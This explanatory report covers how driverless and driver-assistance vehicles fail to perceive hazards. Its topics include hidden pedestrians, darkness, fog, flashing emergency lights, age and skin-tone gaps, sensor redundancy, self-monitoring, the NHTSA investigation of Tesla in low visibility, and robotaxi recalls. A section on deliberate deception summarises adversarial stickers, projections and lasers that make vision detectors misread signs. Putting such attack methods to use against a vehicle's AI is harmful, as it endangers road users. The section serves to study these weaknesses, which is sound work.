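It does measure the effect of hiding part of a nearer person, by comparing miss rates for people with each joint visible and hidden. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A parked car typically hides the legs of a pedestrian behind it. The table gives results for six of the eight detectors, using the left ankle as an example.

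| Detector | Miss rate, all pedestrians (%) | Increase when the left ankle is hidden (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| F2DNet | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| YOLOv12-X (large) | 18.9 | 32.9 |
| YOLOv12-S (small) | 19.8 | 32.7 |
| YOLOv12-S, retrained on pedestrians | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| MGAN | 41.9 | 31.8 |

An ankle is rarely hidden alone, so the increase also reflects whatever else was hidden. The scoring may exaggerate the increase too. A detection counts only if the area shared by the detector's box and the reference box is at least half of the total area they cover. If the reference box covers the whole body and the detector draws a box around the visible half, the detection can fail this test even though the detector found the person and a car might still brake correctly.

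### Darkness, fog, rain and glare

A camera collects less light in the dark, so random noise makes up more of the image and a person in dark clothing blends into the background. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, using eight detectors and four collections of street images from Europe and the United States. The table shows five of the detectors and the average of all eight.

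| Detector | Adults missed by day (%) | Adults missed at night (%) | Children missed by day (%) | Children missed at night (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5 | 6.8 | 25.6 | 33.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.5 | 7.3 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| YOLOX | 10.8 | 17.8 | 40.8 | 54.9 |
| MGAN | 27.9 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 69.0 |
| ALFNet | 26.5 | 65.1 | 49.4 | 83.1 |
| Average of all eight | 18.8 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 63.2 |

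The average miss rate for adults doubled at night, but the detectors differed greatly in how much they worsened. The performance of ALFNet and MGAN, which specialise in pedestrians, fell far more than that of the best general-purpose detectors. Training data probably explains much of this difference. Khoshkdahan and colleagues say their copies of both were trained on CityPersons, and Li and colleagues list the CityPersons images they used as entirely daytime. Faster R-CNN's performance fell less, which suggests that ordinary street lighting leaves enough information for a detector that has learned to use it.

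Fog removes information before it reaches the sensor. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which the air removes 95% of the light in a beam. A lidar pulse has to go out and come back, so the share of its light that survives, compared with clear air, is

surviving share = 0.05^(2 × distance ÷ visibility).

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, the lidar echo from a pedestrian 50 metres away has a twentieth of the strength it would have in clear air. At 100 metres it has a four-hundredth. Droplets near the sensor also send back echoes, which can look like objects. A camera retains about 22% of the pedestrian's contrast at 50 metres, because the light it receives crosses the fog once, while lidar's light travels out and back. These figures are calculated rather than measured on roads, on the assumption that fog affects lidar's infrared light much as it affects visible light.

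Measurements with real images are scarce because datasets contain few images of bad weather. Li and colleagues had 277 images with rain, 3,800 without, and too few with fog or snow to analyse. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) tested a driving planner on six collections of rare scenes. The planner's perception score was worst in scenes that required it to interpret traffic signs and second worst in scenes with low visibility. Rain and snow could hide small obstacles and blur the edges of lanes.

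More bad-weather training data seems to help. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes a model that uses dashcam video to warn of collisions. After its developers added clips of fog, rain and snow to the training data, it scored at least 0.90 out of 1 in all three conditions, on a measure that penalises both missed events and false alarms. But a model can predict a crash without locating every pedestrian in the scene, and training cannot recover an echo that never returned to the sensor. Nor can it recover detail from the part of a camera image where low sun has driven the sensor to its maximum reading.

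### Flashing emergency lights

NHTSA investigated a series of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit parked emergency vehicles. Driver distraction was a major cause, but it does not explain why the software failed to stop the cars. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the emergency vehicles' flashing lights could be part of the reason.

In one experiment, researchers parked a white Honda Civic with red and blue lights on its roof and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 with them on. They then ran four open detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and for three of the detectors they fell below 0.4. In one frame the score was 0.03. If a system discards detections below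 0.5, the car disappears from its object list whenever the score falls below that threshold.

The cause is lens flare, in which bright light scatters inside the camera and changes the car's colours in the image. In a separate recording, the researchers measured the flashes with a light sensor and found a peak at about 1.3 per second. The detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. The effect also appeared with cameras from six other driver-assistance products, and it was worst in the dark. With the lights flashing, one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. The pattern and colour of the lights also mattered. One detector hardly lost the car when it had a set of blue lights, but with a red and blue set its confidence was below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames.

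Three open tracking programs did not bridge such short gaps, although tracking software might be expected to do so by keeping a record that a car was there a moment ago. A developer could design a tracker to keep objects for longer, but it would also keep false detections for longer.

Missing training data seems to be part of this problem too. A large collection of US driving images contained no emergency lights flashing at night, so the researchers added artificial ones to about 27,500 night images and retrained the detectors. On real videos of emergency vehicles, this raised Faster R-CNN's average confidence from 0.63 to 0.80. Filtering out the flare before detection added only 0.01. YOLOv3 needed both the retraining and the filter to improve from 0.50 to 0.71. These figures measure only confidence, so they don't show whether the retrained detectors also reported more cars that weren't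 there.

Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector and acknowledge that it may behave differently. NHTSA told them it was aware of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" when emergency lights were flashing ahead. NHTSA's statement makes the explanation more plausible but does not establish what happened in any of the Tesla crashes.

### Age and skin tone

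The claim that automated vehicles are worse at detecting people with dark skin comes largely from *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). They labelled the skin tone of 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in US driving images and ran eight versions of two common detectors. Their score accounts for both missed and false detections, and counts a detection as correct only if its box matches the reference box closely enough. Under a strict matching threshold, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. Under the looser threshold that most pedestrian studies use, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%.

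The detectors therefore found people in both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around those with darker skin. Even that finding is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues calculated that, with only 100 darker-skinned people, a single detector's score could be off by 17 points. They were somewhat reassured that the gap appeared in all eight versions and on a larger set of images. But the eight versions were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement does little to rule out chance.

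Li and colleagues used a larger set of skin-tone labels, covering 3,513 people, from the same US image collection and applied the looser test. Their detectors missed 29.7% of darker-skinned people and 30.2% of lighter-skinned people. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. Neither study found much of a gap under the looser test, so the two conflict less than their headline findings suggest.

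Later papers have made these findings less clear. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites a paper by Li and others, apparently this one, for the finding that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often. The current version of Li's paper does not report that finding. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the 2019 study for lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light, but at night that study measured a higher score for darker-skinned people, although there were only 15 of them.

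The evidence on age is much stronger. Li and colleagues found that the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. All eight detectors missed children more often, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. The images included only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, but a gap this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. Faster R-CNN, one of the best detectors, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults.

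Children are smaller than adults, and Li and colleagues showed that the pedestrians detectors miss tend to be small in the image. Researchers would have to compare children with adults who appear equally tall to find out whether size is the whole explanation. The practical effect is similar either way, because a 1.2-metre child has to be about 30% closer than a 1.7-metre adult to appear the same height. The gap between women and men was much smaller than the gap between children and adults. It was negligible by day, and at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

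All of these studies used single camera images. Lidar and radar do not record skin colour the way a camera does, so a vehicle that uses them should be less affected by any skin-tone gap in its cameras. These sensors are less likely to remove the age gap, because a child also returns fewer lidar points and a weaker radar echo than an adult. Even if a vehicle detected all pedestrians equally well, it could still treat them unequally when deciding whether to give way. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examines this decision, in which human drivers are known to show racial and gender bias that language models can reproduce.

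### Deliberate deception

Someone may also alter a sign or an object to make a detector fail. Attackers with access to the network can calculate which changes to an image would most affect its output, and these changes may look to a person like graffiti or wear. On a road, the alteration has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. In a well-known 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The network they had targeted, a research model rather than the software of a production car, classified it as a different sign in 84.8% of the video frames.

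Attacks on production cars have had more mixed results. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues reported testing published attacks against the sign recognition in commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but overall success was much lower than the laboratory results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so hiding the sign for only part of the car's approach has no effect. Feldman and colleagues note in their review that other researchers have used projected images, lasers and printed patches to make real driver-assistance systems react wrongly.

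Feldman and colleagues also cite an objection to this line of research: an error in one AI component does not necessarily cause a collision. A driverless car may have the stop sign on its map, and its lidar still detects the cross traffic. Laboratory success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an attack would cause a crash, although the tests on real cars show that the weakness also exists outside research models.

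### Larger models and vision-language models

Making a detector larger has done little to improve detection of partly hidden people. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the large version of YOLOv12 did barely better than the small one, and hiding pedestrians' ankles reduced the performance of both about equally. Retraining the small version on pedestrian images helped more with hidden ankles, but slightly raised the overall miss rate at the 0.25 threshold. Size helped more in *Beyond the Beep*, where animals were the hardest category. The smallest model scored 67.0% on warning of collisions with animals, a larger one 73.4% and the full model 78.9%.

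Vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, are trained on enormous general datasets. These probably include geese and wheelchairs, even if driving datasets contain hardly any. *Semantic-Drive* gives two examples in which such a model correctly identified a wheelchair and a skip blocking the road. Two selected examples cannot establish how often such models succeed.

In *AutoDrive-QA*, Khalili and Smyth (2025) tested several vision-language models on 5,125 multiple-choice questions about road scenes. The best, GPT-4V, answered 74.9% of the perception questions correctly, while human experts scored nearly 100% on a sample of 200 questions covering perception, prediction and planning. GPT-4V dates from 2023 and newer models are far more capable, so the result is a poor guide to what is possible in 2026. The format also limits what the test shows about driving, even with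 newer models. Choosing the right description from a list is easier than reporting, unprompted, where every pedestrian is, and a moving car needs answers quickly.

Retraining a general model on driving data can also undo some of its advantage, because the model can forget part of what it knew before. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* deals with this problem. The model may be most likely to lose the knowledge of rare things that made it attractive.

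For now, these models may be more useful for preparing training data than in the car. Ma and colleagues used one to diagnose a planner's failures, then generated artificial video of similar scenes and retrained the planner on it. This corrected 62.5% of the failures and reduced the collision rate by 39% on a public data set, and corrected 49.8% and reduced the rate by 27% on Li Auto's own. The figures do not separate perception errors from errors in prediction or planning.

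### Do these results apply to deployed vehicles?

Companies can reasonably object that nobody has tested their systems this way. Most robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar, track objects over many frames, learn from large private data sets and stay within an operational design domain (ODD). Even among the open detectors, overall miss rates on the same images ranged from 5.6% to 41.9%, so no figure in this section represents automated vehicles in general. A company's detector may well be better than the best open one.

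Repeated observation should help detection, but less than it would if misses were independent. In that case, a detector that missed a person in 20% of frames would miss her in ten consecutive frames only about once in ten million times. In practice, the misses are related because the same darkness, parked car or unfamiliar shape is there in every frame.

Some of these findings probably apply to companies' own systems. Fog weakens every lidar's echoes, and a distant child covers few pixels in any camera's image. All the detectors the researchers tested, despite their different designs, were also more likely to miss small children and people whose legs were hidden. A company's detector is likely to share these weaknesses to some degree unless its engineers have worked to remove them. But the small differences by skin tone change direction from one detector to the next, so they don't help predict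 how a particular company's system behaves.

Private data sets can also be harder than public ones. Ma and colleagues describe Li Auto's private data set as more challenging, and their method corrected fewer of the failures on it.

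## Can extra sensors or self-monitoring catch what cameras miss?

Most robotaxi companies use cameras, lidar and radar together, so one sensor can detect what another misses in fog, glare or darkness. Tesla uses only cameras, both in the Level 2 cars it sells and in its driverless robotaxis.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla stopped fitting forward radar to its cars in 2021 and later switched it off in older ones. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explaining the decision at the time. He wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He added that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks were the only general solution to self-driving.

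A small calculation shows what the first argument depends on. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 2 metres, and a radar does so with an error of 0.5 metres. The best combination gives each measurement a weight proportional to 1 ÷ error², and the result has an error of

combined error = 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ camera error² + 1 ÷ radar error²).

Here that is 0.49 metres, slightly better than the radar alone. By this formula, a second sensor never makes the estimate worse, provided that both sensors measured the same object. Older car radars measure height poorly, so an echo from an overhead sign can look like a stopped car. If the sign is 40 metres away and the real car is 80, the software gives the radar 94% of the weight and places the car at about 42 metres, so the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. The developer could have the software ignore the radar whenever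 the camera disagrees, but then the radar adds little in fog, when the camera is the one that is wrong.

Musk's argument is about whether software can work out which sensor to trust. It is stronger against the radar Tesla removed than against newer types that measure height and produce a finer picture. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He said no such radar existed, and Electrek's editor, a frequent critic of Tesla, replied that it did. Electrek now describes the exchange as an admission that radar plus vision is safer. That goes beyond what Musk wrote, because he maintained that ordinary radar made the cars less safe.

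Removing radar did not end false braking either. The braking investigation whose closure Reuters reported covered 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022, so many of them never had a forward radar. Camera-only systems can evidently detect obstacles that aren't there.

Because people can drive by sight, visible light must carry enough information for ordinary driving, but today's cameras and networks may not extract that information. Human drivers also crash in fog. Musk has acknowledged that Tesla's cameras have trouble identifying small animals on dark roads, according to *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

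Tesla's third argument is about data. The company has claimed that its worldwide fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that its software can therefore react safely to any scenario, "no matter how rare". That is roughly 200 million miles a day, so an event that occurs once in 100 million miles happens to a Tesla about twice a day. No fleet with lidar drives nearly as far, and cheaper sensors help Tesla sell the cars that collect the data. But somebody still has to find those two events in 200 million miles of driving, label them and train the software on them, and more data cannot restore what fog hid from the camera.

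### The case for lidar and radar

Lidar and radar measure distance directly, which matters most for objects the software cannot recognise. Laser echoes from a skip in the lane show a solid surface 40 metres ahead, even if the training data included no skips. Camera software can also estimate which parts of a scene are solid, but it relies on a trained network that may be wrong about unfamiliar shapes.

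The sensors also fail in different conditions. Radar keeps working in low sun and fog, where cameras can fail, but it cannot replace cameras because it cannot detect the color of a traffic light.

The most direct comparisons come from public data sets on which researchers test detectors with different sensors. One, nuScenes, contains 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Its detection score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a system finds with how accurately it estimates their position, size, heading and speed. The table shows results that researchers reported for their own systems in BEVFormer (Zhiqi Li et al., 2022), StreamPETR (Shihao Wang et al., 2023), TransFusion (Xuyang Bai et al., 2022) and BEVFusion (Zhijian Liu et al., 2022).

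| System | Sensors | nuScenes score |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 56.9 |
| StreamPETR | Cameras | 67.6 |
| TransFusion, lidar version | Lidar | 70.2 |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 72.9 |

Cameras with lidar did best, but within about a year their lead over cameras alone fell from 16 points to about 5. Later systems of both kinds have scored higher.

These scores are a limited guide to safety. They penalise errors in distance, where cameras are weakest, even when the error would not change how a car drives. The scoring also leaves out any object that returned no lidar or radar points, which favours lidar. However, the scores may understate radar's benefit, because the scenes include rain and darkness but not dense fog, where radar should help most.

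Mario Bijelic and colleagues drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe to collect data in bad weather, and described the results in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020). Bad weather was so rare even there that they could not train on it, so they trained their network on clear-weather data and designed it to rely more on whichever sensor was providing more information at that moment. The network outperformed single sensors and simpler combinations in fog and snow, which suggests that software can learn to handle conflicting sensors. The researchers measured detection rather than collisions.

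Some evidence also supports Tesla's use of cameras without radar. In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, tested a Model 3 without radar and again gave the car its top safety award. The braking tests showed that a camera can replace radar for emergency braking in good visibility, but they did not cover fog or glare.

Comparing crash rates between fleets on public roads cannot currently show whether extra sensors help, because companies that use lidar also tend to have detailed maps, smaller operational design domains and different software. Any of these could explain a difference in crashes.

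### What redundancy buys

Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1 hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same hazard is 1 in a million. Redundancy is appealing because two mediocre detectors together could match a single detector with a thousandth of their individual miss rate.

The benefit shrinks quickly if some misses have a common cause. Let *p* be the chance that one sensor misses a hazard, and *s* the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting both sensors. Then

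chance that both miss = *s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)².

The first term covers the shared causes. The second covers hazards that the sensors miss separately, by coincidence.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Hazards missed by both, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

When the shared portion is 5%, shared causes account for 50 of the 51 joint misses. A third sensor with the same weakness would reduce the total only from 51 to 50. Halving each sensor's miss rate would reduce the total to 25, and cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1% would reduce it to 11. Once a vehicle has two reasonable sensors, its engineers may gain more by looking for shared causes than by adding hardware.

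The calculation also assumes that the car brakes if either sensor reports a hazard, so a false alarm from either one makes it brake needlessly. If each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless scenes, and all errors are independent, the car will brake needlessly in about 2 of every 1,000.

| Rule for braking | Hazards missed, per million | False alarms, per million harmless scenes |
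|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors reports it | 1 | About 2,000 |
| Both of two sensors report it | About 2,000 | 1 |
| At least two of three report it | About 3 | About 3 |

When two sensors disagree, a system can act on either one's detection, which risks false alarms, or require both to agree, which risks misses. Tesla complains about this ambiguity. With three sensors, a majority vote greatly reduces both kinds of error. Real systems combine probabilities instead of counting votes, which can work better than either two-sensor rule, but only if the probabilities are accurate. Majority voting works badly if two of the three sensors are weak in the same conditions. In fog, for example, the camera and lidar can both miss a pedestrian and outvote the radar that detected them.

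### What the sensors have in common

Some physical causes can make a camera and other sensors fail together. A parked car that hides a child from the camera also hides her from a lidar on the same roof, and spray from a lorry can coat several sensors at once.

Different sensors can also share errors that come from training. People usually label a driving scene once, and engineers then train the camera, lidar and radar networks on the same labels. If the labellers skipped wheelchair users or gave them the wrong category, every network learns the same mistake. The networks may also share a list of categories, in which case none of them can correctly classify an object that isn't on it.

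A single fusion algorithm can make poor use of data from working sensors. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman, but the tracking program kept discarding her tracking history. In San Francisco, a Cruise camera had the victim's legs in view while the software classified the collision as a side impact. More sensors would probably not have changed either outcome. These cases are the best argument for Tesla's priorities, but they support better software in any car and give no reason to remove a sensor.

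Engineers can reduce these dependencies by letting separate detectors trigger braking on their own. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, has developed one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each meant to drive without the other. It calls the design True Redundancy. The two subsystems still need a common component to decide between them, and they may be built on the same labelling practices and assumptions about how pedestrians behave.

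A company cannot assume that the remaining overlap is small. If it tests *n* hazards and the two sensors never both miss the same one, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of joint misses is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To demonstrate a rate below 1 in a million, it therefore needs about 3 million test hazards without a joint miss. Multiplying the sensors' separate miss rates takes far less testing, but is valid only if the misses are independent.

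### How a vehicle checks its own perception

The simplest checks test the sensor itself. Software can measure whether a camera image has lost sharpness or contrast, which may indicate dirt, fog or glare. If a lidar usually receives echoes from a building 80 metres away but now receives nothing from beyond 40 metres, something has reduced its range. These checks can detect a problem before any hazard appears.

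A second approach uses the detector's confidence scores. Ideally, nine in ten of the objects that a detector scores at 0.9 would be real. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern networks are often more confident than their accuracy justifies, although engineers can correct much of this with a separate set of test images. The correction may fail in weather that those images did not include. A more basic problem is that a person the detector never reported has no score. One partial remedy is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

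Other monitors test whether the input is unfamiliar. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If its developers train it only on ordinary road scenes, it should rebuild those well and unusual scenes badly, so the software can raise an alarm when

average of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)² > threshold.

But an unusual sunset may be harmless, and a pedestrian in dark clothing on an ordinary street may not look unusual at all.

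A vehicle can also compare readings from its different sensors. If lidar measures a solid surface where the camera software reports empty road, one of them is wrong, and the vehicle can slow down without knowing which. A camera-only car can compare cameras whose views overlap, but fog and low sun may affect them at the same time.

Comparing detections over time needs no extra hardware. People and cars don't vanish from open road, so if a tracked pedestrian disappears without passing behind anything, the software can record that it has lost track of her and keep leaving space for her. Cruise's software failed to do this.

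Few experiments report both how many failures a monitor catches and how often it is wrong. Quazi Marufur Rahman, Niko Sünderhauf and Feras Dayoub reported both in *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019). They trained a second network on the internal signals of a traffic-sign detector to recognise when the detector had overlooked a sign. At a setting that caught 80% of the overlooked signs, about 10% of the second network's alarms were false on a Belgian image collection and about 9% on a German one. The experiment tested only traffic signs, not pedestrians.

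A more recent experiment had a better result in an easier setting. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Ruben Grewal, Paolo Tonella and Andrea Stocco (2024) drove a simulated car in abnormal conditions and with deliberately damaged software. Disagreement among several networks predicted most of the times the car left the road, several seconds ahead and without false alarms. The simulator's roads were much simpler than a real city's, with far fewer harmless oddities that could cause a false alarm.

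On real roads, as with hard braking, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones because impairment is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of impaired minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. If 1 minute in 1,000 is impaired, then in 100,000 minutes the monitor gives 80 correct alarms and 999 false ones, or about one false alarm every 100 minutes. A supervising driver may learn to ignore the alarms, and a driverless taxi that pulled over for each one would be impractical.

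### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

The main public evidence about self-monitoring in production cars comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). The driver must supervise FSD, which is a Level 2 system, but the car is still supposed to warn the driver when its cameras are too impaired to rely on. NHTSA is investigating whether it does.

NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024, after four crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed this preliminary stage and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, as recorded in its closing and opening documents, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). After an engineering analysis, the agency usually either closes a case or seeks a safety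 recall. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception and the check on perception failed together, as one would expect when both depend on the same cameras.

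Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which Jalopnik calls a failing grade. Even those three might not have been avoided, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver responds to it. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

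Tesla has said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance from glare. The term appears to mean that the network uses the camera sensor's raw readings, before ordinary image processing discards some detail in very bright and very dark areas. That could help considerably with moderate glare, but not with saturated pixels or dust.

The fourth of the 24 requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, is for the emails, test records and technical reports behind "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of driving by vision alone. Electrek infers from the title that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's analysis showing that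 radar catches situations cameras miss. That may be right, but the contents are not public, and the title could equally describe a systematic comparison or a presentation about a handful of incidents.

Some of the other requests may prove more informative. NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which visibility problems it cannot recognise at all. The agency also wants counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the visibility monitor. These counts would show how well the monitor works. NHTSA also asks whether changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility caused more missed detections, which the closed braking investigation did not resolve. Finally, it asks for monthly mileage by driving mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the nine known crashes. There may have been more than nine, because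 Tesla's crash data is incomplete.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A quieter alert is less annoying if many alerts are false, but a driver is more likely to miss it when it is correct. The agency asks whether Tesla's public statements are accurate, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, had already questioned the company in 2025 about a statement that an update would reduce the need for driver attention.

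Glare may weaken driver monitoring at the same time as it weakens the cameras facing the road. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that, according to Tesla's manual, camera-based driver monitoring does not activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes or the light is poor. Tesla has other ways to check attention, such as asking the driver to apply force to the steering wheel. Still, people put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so glare is a plausible shared cause of both problems.

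Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", because Tesla had said it needed more time to locate and compile the material. Much of that material may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier answer. When the case was upgraded, nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were either fully redacted or requests for redaction, according to the trucking publication Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. A Digital Trends timeline running to mid-October 2026 lists neither a safety recall nor a closure of the case.

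The investigation does not test whether radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar probably would have detected a moving vehicle ahead in dust or glare. It is less certain that radar would have detected a stationary vehicle, because older systems often filtered out stationary echoes to avoid braking for signs and bridges. The evidence against Tesla's degradation detection is stronger than the evidence about any particular sensor, because late or missing warnings are a failure whatever sensors the car uses.

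### What can a driverless car do when it cannot see?

A Level 2 car can hand the problem to its driver. A driverless car has to solve it, and usually the best first step is to slow down until it can stop within the distance at which it can still detect things. If the car takes half a second to begin braking, the highest safe speed *v* satisfies

0.5 × *v* + *v*² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = detection distance.

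The table assumes a stationary obstacle, and braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road or 4 on a wet one.

| Detection distance (m) | Highest speed, dry road (mph) | Highest speed, wet road (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 59 |
| 50 | 52 | 40 |
| 25 | 35 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | 16 |

The calculation is only useful if the car can estimate its detection distance accurately, so it depends on the self-monitoring described above. An overestimate is dangerous. If the car's estimate for detecting a pedestrian on a wet road is 50 metres but the true distance is 25, it may drive at 40 mph when the calculation would allow only 27.

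If slowing down is not enough, the car can leave the motorway at the next exit, pull onto the shoulder or, as a last resort, stop in its lane. SAE International calls the resulting stopped state a minimal risk condition, though "minimal" is relative and the risk may still be high.

Two fatal crashes illustrate the danger of stopping in a lane, though they involved Level 2 Teslas rather than driverless cars. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that one 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida motorway on an October evening in 2025, and another stopped on an Arizona motorway shortly after 3 am later that month. Lorries hit the first and a pickup truck hit the second from behind. Both drivers died. Electrek had matched the crashes to reports in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged and the car was stationary.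 Tesla redacted its account of each crash, so nobody outside the company and NHTSA can tell whether a perception error, a deliberate fallback or something else stopped the cars.

Stopping in the lane is more dangerous in fog, because the drivers behind cannot see well either. Pulling over avoids that danger but requires the car to find a clear shoulder using sensors it has flagged as unreliable. Pulling over can also be the wrong manoeuvre, as it was for the Cruise car with a woman underneath. A remote assistant can help with an ambiguous scene but sees it through the vehicle's own sensors, so the assistant may have no more information than the car if fog or dirt has obscured them.

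Extra sensors are useful even when they are not good enough for normal driving. If its cameras were blinded, a car could use radar to avoid the vehicle ahead and lidar to find the edge of the road for the half-minute it takes to reach a safe place. A camera-only car needs another camera to stay clear, or has to rely on its map and its memory of the road for a few seconds. Operators can avoid some of these situations by checking the forecast and keeping vehicles off the road, but a dust cloud or low sun around a bend comes without warning.

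It is not publicly known how Tesla's driverless robotaxis handle such a moment. In 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla about the robotaxis' safety in poor weather. InsideEVs reported that Tesla claimed all of its answers were confidential business information.

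## What do the robotaxi safety recalls show?

More is public about the failures of Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Amazon's Zoox, because both have filed safety recalls. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, which publishes the report. In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a garage for the fix, and some never do. A robotaxi company owns its fleet and updates the software itself, usually before it files the report.

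The companies write these reports, and most are short. Waymo left the field for the defect's cause blank in its reports on towed vehicles, gates, school buses, floods and construction zones, so readers have to infer the cause from the rest of the form. The last column of the table gives these inferences, with "Decision" covering prediction and planning.

| Filed | What the vehicle met | What the software did | Vehicles | Remedy | Failure |
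|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Waymo: pickup truck under tow | Detected it but predicted the wrong path | 444 | Software | Decision |
| June 2024 | Waymo: utility pole | Detected it but rated it as harmless to hit | 672 | Software and map | Perception |
| May 2025 | Waymo: gates and chains | Drove into them | 1,212 | Software | Undetermined |
| May 2025 | Zoox: car edging out of a driveway | Detected it but predicted the wrong path | 270 | Software | Decision |
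| May 2025 | Zoox: person lying beside the vehicle | Could lose the person and drive off | 270 | Software | Perception |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo: stopped school bus | Slowed or stopped, then drove on | 3,067 | Software | Decision |
| Dec 2025 | Zoox: junctions | Crossed lane lines needlessly | 332 | Two software updates | Both |
| May 2026 | Waymo: flooded road | Detected water, slowed, then drove on | 3,791 | Limits on where and when to drive; final remedy in development | Decision |
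| June 2026 | Waymo: closed ramps and motorway construction | Drove in at speed | 3,871 | Software and operating changes | Perception in Phoenix; undetermined in the Bay Area |
| July 2026 | Zoox: heavy smoke | Drove into a fire scene | 105 | Software | Perception |

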